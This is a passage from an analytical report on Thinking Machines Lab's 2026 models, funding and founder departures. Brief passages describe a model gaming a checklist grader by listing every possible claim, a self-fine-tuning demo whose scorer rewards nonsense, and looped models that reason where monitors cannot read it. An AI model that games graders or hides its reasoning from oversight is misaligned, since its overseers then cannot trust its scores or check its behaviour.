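A more convincing use of the service than the chemistry project appeared in March. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, Scott Jeen and Matthew Aitchison of the forecasting company Mantic described how they retrained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave it about 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a certain date, and rewarded it for assigning a higher probability to the actual outcome.

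On questions from a 2025 forecasting tournament, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with the best general models. Answering 50% to every question would score 0, and perfect foresight would score 100. Always answering with the rate at which such events usually happen would score 22.3. Jeen and Aitchison were writing as customers on the company's site, so they had little reason to dwell on failures. Still, they had raised a cheap, freely available model to about the level of much more expensive ones at a task people pay for.

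In May, the company previewed its "interaction models" for live conversation. Murati discussed them again in June. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) called the occasion her first appearance in 18 months.

Many voice assistants chain several programs. One waits for the speaker to finish and turns the speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another reads it aloud. The speaker can't easily correct the model halfway through its reply. Thinking Machines Lab wants a single model to take in sound and images as they arrive. Someone planning a kitchen could then point a camera at a wall and say "no, the other one" while the model is still talking.

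### The July statement of purpose

About a week before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab published *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, a long essay on why it was doing this work. The essay sets out four activities: training strong models, building tools to customise them, designing better ways for people to communicate with them, and publishing research.

The company's case for customisation draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners fail because useful knowledge is scattered among the people doing the work. A shopkeeper knows which items to put by the door, and a chef knows when a sauce is right, but neither could write down everything they know. The company accepts that AI can do without such knowledge in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and nothing relevant is hidden, but thinks that in other fields a single model trained in one place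 will always miss some of it.

The company also applies the argument to values. A few laboratories now decide how the most widely used models behave, which gives whoever controls those laboratories a great deal of power. Customers can write instructions in a prompt, but the company says prompts change only a model's surface behavior. It therefore wants customers to be able to change the model's parameters.

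Hayek's argument is an awkward fit for fine-tuning, because much of the knowledge he had in mind changes from day to day. A shop that retrains its model on Monday will still have Monday's prices in it on Friday, so it would do better to put the current price list in the prompt. Fine-tuning is better suited to things that change slowly, such as how an insurer judges a doubtful claim. The argument about values is stronger, but a customer who can change a model's values can also remove its safeguards. The company concedes this and says it is researching ways to make models safer without taking ownership away from users. It also sells fine-tuning, so it has a commercial interest in people believing they need it.

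### How Inkling works

Inkling came out on 15 July, more than a year after Murati founded the company (Ghaffary, 2026, *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*). The model accepts text, images and sound, and answers in text.

It is a mixture-of-experts model, one of the sparse designs that Zoph had worked on at Google. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains 256 smaller networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. The router sends the token to the six highest-scoring experts, and two more experts process every token. The layer then combines their results, giving more weight to the experts that scored higher.

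Inkling has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion for each token, or about 4.2%, as Raschka calculates in an independent review of the design. That share is higher than six experts out of 256 would suggest, because some parts of the model always run, including those that relate one token to another. The word "expert" is a little misleading, because nobody assigns the experts subjects such as law or French. The router learns during training how to divide tokens among them, and the result is often hard to interpret.

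The 41 billion active parameters largely determine how much computing each token takes, but a computer has to hold all 975 billion in memory because the model could use any of them for the next token. At two bytes each, they take up 1.95 terabytes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) specifies at least two terabytes of chip memory, which means eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or sixteen of the older H200s. A compressed version runs on four B300s. Anyone may download Inkling, but most individuals could not run it because they don't have this much hardware.

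### How the company trained it

Thinking Machines Lab trained the model on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. The company says little about the data beyond that it came from public sources, third parties and other AI models. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) writes that the model card is much shorter than those he had come to expect from American laboratories, and that the separate document on training data contains "almost nothing of interest".

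Thinking Machines Lab trained all of Inkling's parameters from scratch, but the model's mixture-of-experts design largely follows DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model. The company also started post-training with examples written by other companies' models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. This stage used a small fraction of the computing, and most of the rest went to reinforcement learning, in which Inkling made more than 30 million attempts at various tasks.

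During that training, the company used an automated grader to compare Inkling's answers with a checklist of what a good answer should contain. A model can exploit such a grader by listing every claim that might be on the checklist, whether or not it is true. So the company added a second grader, which checked claims against the web and took marks off for those that failed. For short factual questions, the company also set the rewards so that a guess would score higher on average than "I don't know" only if it was likely to be right.

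### Results, and why a firm might choose it

The company said Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", and its own results support this. The table compares Inkling with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, two Chinese open-weight models (Kimi K2.6 from Moonshot and GLM 5.2 from Z.ai) and Claude Fable 5, a closed model from Anthropic.

| Test | Inkling | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Kimi K2.6 | GLM 5.2 | Claude Fable 5 |
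|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only (very hard academic questions) | 29.7% | 26.6% | 35.9% | 40.1% | 53.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 77.6% | 70.7% | 80.2% | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work at a command line) | 63.8% | 56.4% | 71.3% | 82.7% | 84.6% |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 43.9% | 32.4% | 38.7% | 38.1% | 68.3% |
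| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 79.8% | 81.4% | 76.0% | 73.3% | 63.5% |

Inkling beat Nvidia's model on four of these five tests but trailed both Chinese models in reasoning and coding. Small gaps mean little because some scores come from the models' developers, who did not all run the tests the same way.

A firm might still prefer Inkling because it can modify the model and keep it. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes the release as a bet that businesses care less about having the cleverest general model than about having one of their own. For example, an insurer that wants to sort recorded phone calls by urgency could fine-tune Inkling on thousands of calls its staff had already sorted, then download the result and run it on its own servers. It would not have to send recordings to an outside supplier while using the model. The Apache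 2.0 licence allows commercial use. Inkling also lets users set how long it reasons before answering. On Terminal-Bench it matched Nemotron 3 Ultra using a third of the tokens, which matters to a firm that will run the model millions of times.

It is harder to argue for Inkling over the Chinese models, because they are open too and Tinker's customers could fine-tune Kimi K2.6 on the same service. Inkling's advantages over them are more specific: it understands speech, it answered better on the factual test above, and the company trained it to respond directly on subjects that other models may censor. It was also better at refusing harmful requests, scoring 78% on FORTRESS, a test of requests about weapons and violence, against 71% for GLM 5.2 and 66% for Kimi K2.6. But an owner can train those refusals away, and the company was still studying how fine-tuning affected safety when it released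 the model.

To advertise customisation, the company had Inkling fine-tune itself to avoid the letter "e". The model wrote the training program, ran it on Tinker and passed its own test in about 27 minutes. The published scoring code gives full marks to any answer without an "e", including nonsense, so the demonstration is better evidence of Inkling's ability to operate Tinker than of the quality of the model it produced.

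### Later models

On 30 July the company published the finished version of Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion parameters and uses 12 billion for each token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) describes its performance as comparable to Inkling's at about a quarter of the size. Outside testing supported this. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) gave it 40 on an index that combines many benchmarks, against 41 for Inkling. The smaller model did slightly better on some reasoning tests but, as The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* notes, it was weaker on factual knowledge. In the July preview it scored 21% on SimpleQA, less than half of Inkling's score. Smaller models commonly have this weakness because they have fewer parameters in which to store facts.

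Inkling 2 Small followed on 5 November, with 594 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Inkling-Small. It scored 31 on a new, harder version of the index, on which Inkling-Small scored 13, down from 40 on the earlier version. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) found the biggest gains in multi-step tasks. On AutomationBench, for instance, the score rose from 5% to 46%.

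Inkling 2 Small also invented answers less often, mainly because it attempted fewer questions, 53% compared with 77% before. The share it got right rose only from 32% to 34%. It produced about four times as many tokens as its predecessor and cost almost six times as much per task, at $1.18. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same overall score and cost $7.77.

Axios had warned in July that the company's later models might not be open. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) explains that the model would first be available only through Tinker while outsiders tested its safety. The company planned to release the parameters a week later. Artificial Analysis calculated that the release would make Inkling 2 Small the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still scored higher on most of the coding tests that Thinking Machines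 Lab reported.

The latest release of the year, Inkling 2 Mini, came out on 20 November and is small enough to run on a laptop. It has 26.4 billion parameters and takes up about 20 gigabytes. Constantin (2026) explains in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* that the model saves space by reusing some of its layers. It has 24 layers in four blocks of six. Each token passes once through the first and last blocks and three times through the middle two, the equivalent of 48 layers. In the company's tests, a version without the repeated passes was 7.5% cheaper to train but needed 140% more computing when run to perform as well.

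This method has a safety drawback. Developers often check a reasoning model's behavior by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A looped model can do more of its reasoning internally, where nobody can read it, and the company noted that this "matters for monitoring".

### Whether the company lacked direction

In January, Heath wrote in Sources that the company had not been training a foundation model, and Inkling's release six months later doesn't prove him wrong. By a common rule of thumb, training a model on its main body of data takes about six calculations per active parameter for each token, or roughly 11 trillion trillion calculations for Inkling. With 2,000 chips (a hypothetical number), each doing a thousand trillion calculations a second, this would have taken about two months. Training could therefore have begun in the spring, although gathering the data and testing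 the design must have taken longer.

His sources' complaint that the company had no clear strategy looks weaker now. In 2025 it promised AI that people could customise and that worked with sound and images, and in 2026 it released such models and tools. It produced four models in just over four months, which would be unlikely without some idea of what it was building. But Murati may have settled some arguments only after January, perhaps more easily because several of the people who disagreed with her had left.

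The business strategy is harder to judge. Thinking Machines Lab lets people download Inkling for free, and other firms can charge for running it. The company earns money when customers use Tinker, but Tinker also hosts competing models. The plan for live conversation is also less settled than it seemed in the summer. The company designed Inkling partly to do the slower reasoning behind its interaction models, which required Inkling to understand speech. But Inkling 2 Small does not accept audio, and neither does Inkling 2 Mini, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026).

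Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz had a point about the company being behind its competitors. When Inkling came out, the best closed models and some free ones from China were well ahead of it.

It is unclear how much of the year's work was Chintala's. As chief technology officer he presumably had a large part in it, and his years of making training software reliable would have been useful on a training run of Inkling's size. But the company did not say who led Inkling when it announced the model, and both Tinker and the plan to build multimodal models predated him.

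## Investor confidence and the attempt to raise money

When Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz left, Murati was trying to sell new shares in Thinking Machines Lab at about four times the price investors had paid six months earlier. She wanted up to $5 billion at a valuation of at least $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*, which summarised The Information's November 2025 reporting. The money was for research, new staff and computing power.

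### The arithmetic of the round

A start-up usually raises money by creating and selling new shares. Existing holders keep their shares but own a smaller percentage of the company, which is called dilution. The amount of dilution depends on the price of the new shares.

Suppose the company had 1.2 billion shares after its 2025 seed round, worth $10 each, which gives the $12 billion valuation. (The number of shares is invented, but it doesn't affect the percentages.) If new investors then value the company at $50 billion before their investment, each share costs $41.67, and $5 billion buys 120 million new shares, or 9.1% of the company. The seed investors' stake falls from 16.7% to 15.2%, but it is worth $8.3 billion, compared with the $2 billion they paid for it.

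At the old price of $10 a share, the same $5 billion would have bought 500 million new shares, or 29% of the company. Murati, her staff and the seed investors would have given up about three times as much ownership.

It is unclear from reports whether the $50 billion target valuation included the new money. The new investors would have received 10% of the company if it did, and about 9% if it did not.

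### Why the price depended on the staff

Thinking Machines Lab had about 100 employees in January, so a $50 billion valuation came to roughly $500 million per employee. The company has not published its revenue, but Tinker had been open to everyone for only a month. A software company valued at twenty times its yearly sales would need to sell $2.5 billion a year to be worth $50 billion.

Investors were therefore paying for a chance that these particular people would build something enormously valuable. Suppose an investor thinks the company has a 10% chance of becoming worth $500 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. Its expected value is then $50 billion, ignoring the years of waiting. If Zoph, the chief technology officer, leaves and the investor lowers the chance to 8%, the expected value drops to $40 billion. Nobody can measure a two-point change in such a chance, so two sensible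 investors could easily disagree by $10 billion about how much Zoph mattered.

Investors can also learn from departures, because senior researchers know much better than investors do whether the work is going well. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz left when their shares would soon quadruple in value if Murati succeeded, so an investor could reasonably conclude that they doubted she would. The inference is weaker for Zoph because Murati fired him, though he was reportedly thinking of leaving anyway.

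Murati herself had left OpenAI during a major fundraising effort, as The Decoder pointed out in January. OpenAI still closed a $6.6 billion round at a $157 billion valuation a week after she resigned. But OpenAI had ChatGPT and millions of paying customers, which it would keep whoever ran its research, while investors in Thinking Machines had much less to rely on.

### How investors reacted

On the night of the announcements, several investors told Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information that they were "caught completely off-guard". Palazzolo doubted that the news would give them much confidence and added that the company had yet to prove it deserved such a high valuation. The Decoder, citing a later article in The Information, wrote that the week's events had "rattled" some investors, but gave no specifics.

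These investors all spoke anonymously, and none is known to have pulled out of the round because of the departures.

Their surprise suggests that Murati had not warned all of her backers about the trouble among the founders. According to the Journal, she had doubted Zoph's work for months. Smaller investors often have no seat on a start-up's board and hear about such problems late, so the larger ones may have known more.

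### Whether the round was already in trouble

The best evidence that the departures did not cause the fundraising problem comes from Heath. He wrote in Sources on 15 January that, according to people close to the company, it had been struggling to raise money for "the last couple of months". That means since about the middle of November, when the plan for the round first became public, only a month after Tulloch left for Meta.

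Heath's sources spoke the day after the firing, when the company probably looked worse, and some of them may have been about to leave. Two months is also not long to raise $5 billion. But their account has separate support, because Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz were reportedly unhappy in part about the difficulty of raising money. If so, the weak fundraising helped cause the departures.

The evidence that the departures further harmed the fundraising is mostly their timing. Murati did not close a round at a $50 billion valuation in the months that followed. Forkast (2026) treats this as a failed round and links it to the "organizational turbulence" of January, but names no investor who withdrew. It also wrongly reports that three co-founders, rather than two, went to OpenAI.

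A term sheet, in which an investor sets out a deal's price and main conditions before the lawyers write the contracts, would help to settle this, but none has become public. If an investor offered $50 billion in December and withdrew the offer after 14 January, Murati probably lost the round because of the departures. If nobody had offered that much by then, she was asking for more than investors would pay. I think the round had probably stalled already, and that losing the chief technology officer ended any chance it had at that price.

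### Meta's interest in buying the company

Investors could also have made money from a sale of the company, and Meta had shown interest in buying it. Digitpatrox's *Meta held talks to buy Thinking Machines, Perplexity, and Safe Superintelligence* reproduces a newsletter that Heath wrote for The Verge in June 2025. He reported that Zuckerberg had recently discussed buying all three companies, but that none of the talks had reached a formal offer, partly because of disagreements over price and strategy.

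Heath described three sets of talks together, so it is unclear which reason applied to Murati. Jin and Hagey later wrote that she had rejected an offer from Zuckerberg. Both reports could be right if he made an informal proposal and she turned it down before anyone wrote down terms.

Price could well have been an obstacle. Investors were about to value the company at $10 billion before their investment, and its shareholders had little reason to accept less from Meta. Meta could have afforded more, since it had just paid over $14 billion in a deal with Scale AI that brought it Alexandr Wang. But Murati may simply not have wanted to work for Zuckerberg. She had left a large company less than a year earlier and had promised to make AI that people could understand and customise.

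By January, Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz were in talks with both Meta and OpenAI about joining one of them as a group, according to Veeravalli. This would have been much worse for investors than a sale, because a company that hires a start-up's staff pays only the staff, not the shareholders. When Meta hired members of the founding team, for example, the seed investors got nothing.

### What investors can do when a founder leaves

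Investors can't force a founder to stay, and in California they can rarely stop one from joining a competitor. They usually rely on vesting to make leaving expensive. If a founder has a 6% stake that vests evenly over four years and leaves after one, the founder keeps 1.5% and the company cancels the rest. Everyone else's share grows slightly, so someone who had 1% now has about 1.05%.

This makes up for the loss only if the company's value falls by less than 4.5%. Losing a chief technology officer could easily do more damage. The company can offer the cancelled shares to a replacement, but it still has to find one. Insurance doesn't help either, since policies on key employees generally cover death or disability, not resignation.

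Large investors also often get a seat on the board, regular financial reports, and a veto over certain decisions, such as selling the company or issuing shares that rank above theirs. These rights can give them early warning of a dispute and some say in what happens next.

Another common protection is the liquidation preference, which lets investors take their money back before founders and employees get anything from a sale. If Thinking Machines Lab's seed investors had a standard one and the company sold for $3 billion, they could take back their $2 billion first, whereas their one-sixth share of the price would be only $500 million. Above $12 billion, they would get more by taking their share. But a preference applies only when somebody buys the company, so it doesn't protect investors if a rival hires the staff one by one.

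Thinking Machines Lab has not published its terms on any of these points, including how much of his stake Zoph kept.

### Murati's control

The investors' position was weaker than usual because Murati's vote on the board outweighs the other directors' votes combined. Delaware, where most large American start-ups are incorporated, allows a company's charter to give one director extra votes.

The other directors could not outvote Murati on firing Zoph or selling to Meta, or make her accept the proposal that Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz made on 12 January. According to Veeravalli, that proposal would have given Zoph the final say over technical decisions. The directors also could not remove her as chief executive, the way OpenAI's board removed Altman in 2023. Murati saw then how much harm a divided board could do, which may be why she wanted this arrangement, though she has not explained it publicly.

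Murati's power still has limits. Directors have legal duties to the company and its shareholders, however many votes they hold. Investors may also have contractual vetoes that no board vote can override. Most importantly, Murati needed more money, and investors who disliked how she had handled the January departures could decline to buy more shares, even though they could not overrule her.

Investors knew about these terms when they bought in, and some may have liked them. They were paying largely for Murati's judgement and her ability to recruit, and her control meant that an argument among the founders could not turn into a fight over who ran the company. But if her judgement was poor, investors had little chance of correcting it.

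### The agreements with Nvidia and Google

On 10 March 2026, eight weeks after the departures, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced that Nvidia had made "a significant investment" in the company, without disclosing the amount or the valuation. Nvidia had already invested in the seed round.

The two companies also agreed to deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, Nvidia's next generation of AI hardware, starting in early 2027. One gigawatt of systems uses roughly as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts in 2025 that a data centre of that size costs $50 billion to $60 billion. Even a successful $5 billion round would cover only about a tenth of that, so Thinking Machines Lab would presumably have to rent the machines or pay for them over many years. The announcement did not specify who would pay, and a deployment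 planned over several years can shrink if funding falls short.

The multibillion-dollar cloud deal with Google followed in April. A deal like this gives a company computing power but also commits it to paying for that power. Murati had raised $2 billion in the seed round and an unknown amount from Nvidia, and these agreements added to the pressure to raise more.

Nvidia's investment is good evidence that Thinking Machines Lab could still attract money, but weaker evidence of what the company was worth, because Nvidia was investing in a customer. Suppose Nvidia puts in $2.5 billion and Thinking Machines Lab spends all of it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has recently kept about 70 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of making its products, so those chips would cost Nvidia around $750 million to make. Nvidia would in effect have paid much less than the official price for its shares. This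 argument is weaker when chips are scarce, since Nvidia could have sold the same chips to another buyer for cash.

### The second attempt

In early September, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported new talks at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the investment. Accel, one of the seed investors, was in talks to lead the round. The article first put the amount at $1 billion or more, a figure many outlets repeated. The Information then revised this to between $5 billion and $6 billion, with Nvidia supplying about half, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*.

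At a $40 billion valuation, $1 billion would buy 2.4% of the company and cover only a small part of the cost of a gigawatt of hardware.

Amir Efrati of The Information wrote on X that the details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had led the seed round and was telling its own investors about the talks. A venture firm likes to report that its holdings have gone up in value, but it would take a serious risk by misleading the people whose money it manages. The talks were very likely real, but the terms may not have been final.

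The same figures were still circulating two months later. On 6 November, Стаценко reported that the company was preparing to raise $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation. Three days later, Realiteti's *Mira Murati drejt një tjetër suksesi* (2026) said the company was close to securing the money. DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元* reported that the company itself had announced the start of the round on 5 November, after talks at a $50 billion valuation had broken down. The DoNews item is labelled as AI-generated, so it adds little.

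By early December 2026, no outlet appears to have reported that the round had closed. The table lists each attempt to raise money and the share of the company that new investors got or would get.

| Date | Amount | Valuation before the investment | New investors' share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | 16.7% | Closed |
| November 2025 | Up to $5 billion | At least $50 billion, if the figure excluded the new money | Up to 9.1% | No reported closing |
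| March 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Nvidia invested |
| September 2026 | $5 billion to $6 billion | At least $40 billion | Up to about 13% | In talks |
| November 2026 | $5 billion | $40 billion | 11.1% | Reportedly close; no reported closing |

The last two rows probably describe the same round at different stages.

### Whether $40 billion is a good result

Forkast sees the drop to $40 billion, from an earlier target it puts at $50 billion to $60 billion, as a worrying sign. It argues that the drop "tells its own story", but allows that a cooler market could be part of the reason.

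There is some evidence that the market had not cooled. Flapping Airplanes, a research company founded in late 2025 to train AI with less data and computing power, raised $1 billion in October at a valuation of $6 billion. That was four times its January valuation, according to *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026). This is only one example, and a valuation of $1.5 billion is easier to quadruple than one of $12 billion. But at least some investors were paying much more for young AI companies in the autumn than at the start of the year, while Murati was asking for less. This suggests that the problem lay with Thinking Machines Lab or its original price.

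I suspect the difficulty in raising money was largely the price. Murati lowered the valuation she was asking for from $50 billion to $40 billion, but nobody is known to have agreed to the higher figure, so the cut doesn't mean her company had lost value. Investors are last known to have bought in at a valuation of $12 billion. A round at $40 billion would more than triple that in about sixteen months, during which Tulloch, Zoph, Metz and, in July, Weng all left. The lower price would also make little difference to existing holders, who would give up 11.1% of the company for $5 billion instead of 9.1%.

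Huang expressed confidence in Thinking Machines in March, when he praised its "world-class team". He had a commercial interest in praising the company, because Nvidia was about to sell it a large number of chips, but Nvidia had also invested in it after Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz left.

Events so far support Huang's view that the company could survive the departures, but also the sceptics' view that it was not worth $50 billion in January. By the autumn, the company had more staff than when Zoph left and had released Inkling, so investors no longer had to rely so heavily on the founders' reputations.

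Even if the round closes, there is reason for some caution about the $40 billion valuation. Accel and Nvidia, the two investors named in reports, already own shares, and a higher price makes those shares look more valuable. Nvidia would also get some of its money back through the company's orders. A large investment from an investor that has no existing stake and sells nothing to the company would be better evidence that the price is fair.

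## Whether companies founded by former laboratory staff are fragile

The press calls Thinking Machines Lab a neolab, a young and heavily funded company that does frontier AI research and is often started by people from larger laboratories. When Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz left, some commentators took it as a sign that neolabs can't keep their people. Others thought they left because researchers change jobs often, and that the big laboratories have the same problem.

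### The case for fragility

Investors fund a neolab because of what a few people have done elsewhere, and large laboratories want to hire those people for the same reason. Zoph's record at OpenAI helped Murati raise money and also made OpenAI want him back.

A neolab also has less to fall back on when such a person leaves. When a senior researcher leaves Google, the company still has its search engine, its chips and billions of users. Heath wrote in Sources the day after the departures that companies at the frontier are "still nothing without their people". The most sought-after researchers are also good at recruiting others, and Axios noted in June that one major departure can lead to more.

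Kahn and Goldman noted that the Chinese start-ups DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had built models that could compete with those of the leading American laboratories, but were not competing for the same researchers. Neolabs may therefore be fragile because they hire from the same small group of people as OpenAI and Meta, and not necessarily because they are young. Those two companies can offer more cash, more computing power and shares that are easier to sell.

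### The case against

Siegler observed in January that every AI research laboratory except Anthropic seemed to be losing co-founders. Only three of OpenAI's eleven co-founders still worked there at the end of 2024, yet it became one of the most valuable private companies in the world.

Google had a worse year for departures than OpenAI. In June 2026 it lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, and John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins. In August its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left after 27 years to start a company, Discovery Loop. Quoc Le, who had developed neural architecture search with Zoph, went with him. Three weeks later, Zoph joined Google.

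*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind staff gave reasons for leaving much like those reported at Thinking Machines Lab: rivals' money, frustration at being behind, and a wish to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. One engineer also described working 60-hour weeks for a long time, and another researcher, Alex Turner, resigned over a contract with the Pentagon. Google could not keep these people even though it has plenty of cash and makes its own chips. A Google spokesperson responded, as any employer would, that people regularly move between technology companies.

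The two sides disagree about whether losing founders makes a company more likely to fail and whether neolabs lose people faster than large laboratories do.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross, an investor who became its chief executive. Meta reportedly tried to buy the company and, when that failed, hired Gross. Sutskever announced on 3 July 2025 that Gross had left on 29 June. In a friendly farewell, Gross called the company's future "very bright", according to CTech's *I expect miracles*.

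The company had raised over $3 billion by then. A year later it had raised more than $7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), and Nvidia had agreed to invest after seeing some of its secret research. Investors evidently did not think Gross's exit was fatal.

It is much harder to say whether the research suffered, because the company has shown so little of it. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested in late August that a first model might be close, but no outlet appears to have reported a release by early December. Gross's departure is also a poor guide to the effect of losing someone like Zoph, because the technical team already reported to Sutskever, who stayed.

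### xAI

Elon Musk recruited eleven co-founders for xAI in 2023, many of them from DeepMind, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All of them had reportedly left by 28 March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).

Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, left in August 2025, and departures sped up the following winter (The Decoder, 2026). Tony Wu, who led reasoning work, announced his exit on 10 February 2026, and Jimmy Ba resigned within a day. On 12 March, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). The last two co-founders had left about two weeks later.

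xAI is the most extreme case, but it doesn't fit the usual explanation of why neolabs lose people. It had a cluster of more than 200,000 Nvidia chips, and SpaceX had just bought it at a valuation of $250 billion. The Next Web concluded that its problems were organisational, not financial. That seems likely, though the sale may also have made it easier for the founders to leave. SpaceX paid in its own shares and was preparing to list them, so the founders could expect to sell their stakes sooner.

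xAI kept going without them. In August, Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that xAI was among several developers whose models ranked above the strongest one Google had released. Some of that model may well have been the departed founders' work, and few companies have an owner who can spend as much as Musk.

### Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built an early chatbot at Google, grew frustrated when the company was slow to release it, and left to found Character.AI. Google rehired them in August 2024. It reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license the start-up's technology, while Character.AI remained a separate legal entity, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*.

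The company survived but became less ambitious, and said it would rely more on other developers' models. Its owners received some compensation for the loss, whereas OpenAI is not known to have paid Thinking Machines Lab anything for Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz.

Google then lost Shazeer too. Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026) pointed out that his move to OpenAI in June 2026 came less than two years after the deal. His career supports both sides, because he left both a start-up he had founded and one of the richest companies in the world.

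Axios distinguished moves like Shazeer's second one from deals in which a large company takes over a start-up's team. It described Nvidia's acqui-hire of the Essential AI team in the same month, including co-founder Ashish Vaswani, as the expected consolidation of start-ups. Founders sometimes want to sell, so counting every such deal as a defection makes neolabs look more fragile than they are.

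### Anthropic

Anthropic was also founded by former laboratory staff, who left OpenAI and started the company in January 2021. Heath wrote on 15 January 2026 that none of the co-founders had ever quit, and this was still true when Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, lists all seven with their current jobs. Each owns about 1.4% of the company.

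The equal shares may have helped keep the founders together by giving them one less thing to argue about. But people also find it easier to stay at a company that is doing well, especially when their stake is worth $14 billion. Anthropic's success may be at least as much a cause of its founders staying as a result of it.

| Company | Co-founders who left | When | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
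| Thinking Machines Lab | 4 of 6 | October 2025 to July 2026 | Released four models; still raising money |
| Safe Superintelligence | 1 of 3 | June 2025 | Raised billions more; no reported model |
| xAI | 11 of 11, not counting Musk | By late March 2026 | SpaceX had bought it in February; it stayed competitive |
| Character.AI | 2 of 2 | August 2024 | Kept operating, with less research of its own |
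| Anthropic | 0 of 7 | As of late October 2026 | Filed to go public |

### Why famous cases mislead

These five companies are a bad sample. All are famous, and four became more famous because somebody left. The news covers founders when they resign but doesn't report that they have stayed.

Suppose former laboratory staff have started 100 companies, and 20 of these lose a founder within two years. Reporters write about 15 of those 20, and about five of the other 80 for some other reason. Someone who knew only the companies in the news would think that three quarters of such start-ups lose a founder, when the true figure is one in five.

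The same reader would draw the wrong conclusion from failures. If a quarter of the companies in each group fail, losing a founder makes no difference to a company's chances. Five of the failed companies will have lost a founder first, and 20 will not have. But the reader would have seen several stories about companies that collapsed after a founder left, and would know of hardly any that kept everyone and still collapsed.

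Companies that keep their founders, such as Reflection AI, are easy to overlook because a founder's staying rarely makes the news. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left DeepMind in 2024 to start Reflection. The issue of Sources that covered the trouble at Thinking Machines Lab also listed Antonoglou, as Reflection's co-founder and chief technology officer, among the speakers at an event in Davos.

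To judge better whether these companies are fragile, researchers would have to list every company that former staff of the large laboratories founded in a given period, before checking who had left, and follow them all for the same length of time. No one appears to have published such a count.

Counting founder departures also requires deciding who counts as a founder. In a footnote to its October filing, Anthropic wrote that Ben Mann, who has been there since the beginning, is "often referred to as a co-founder", but it left him out of the group that will control the company's votes. Less than two weeks earlier, it had called him "cofounder Ben Mann", according to Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*. Mann still works at Anthropic, so the company has lost no founders whether or not he is counted as one. If he had left in September, people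 could have disputed whether it had lost a founder. The definition also affects the figures for Thinking Machines Lab, where counting Schoenholz as a founder would change the losses from four out of six to five out of seven.

### Whether losing founders predicts failure

None of the four companies that lost founders is known to have closed. But survival is a low standard for a company that raised billions of dollars to compete with OpenAI, and so few cases can't settle whether companies founded by former laboratory staff are fragile.

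Even a proper count would not show whether losing founders harms a company. Founders often leave because they can see that a company is in trouble, so companies that lose founders would tend to do worse even if the departures did no harm. At Thinking Machines Lab, difficulty raising money reportedly came before the January resignations and helped cause them.

*Founding Teams and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2021) compared new American companies in which a member of the founding team died early with similar companies that had no such loss. Because these deaths rarely result from a company's poor performance, any later difference between the two groups probably comes from the loss itself. The companies that lost someone ended up smaller and less productive, and fewer of them survived. The harm was greatest when the person was a key member, such as a founder, and when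 the team was small, but losing an ordinary early employee also hurt the company.

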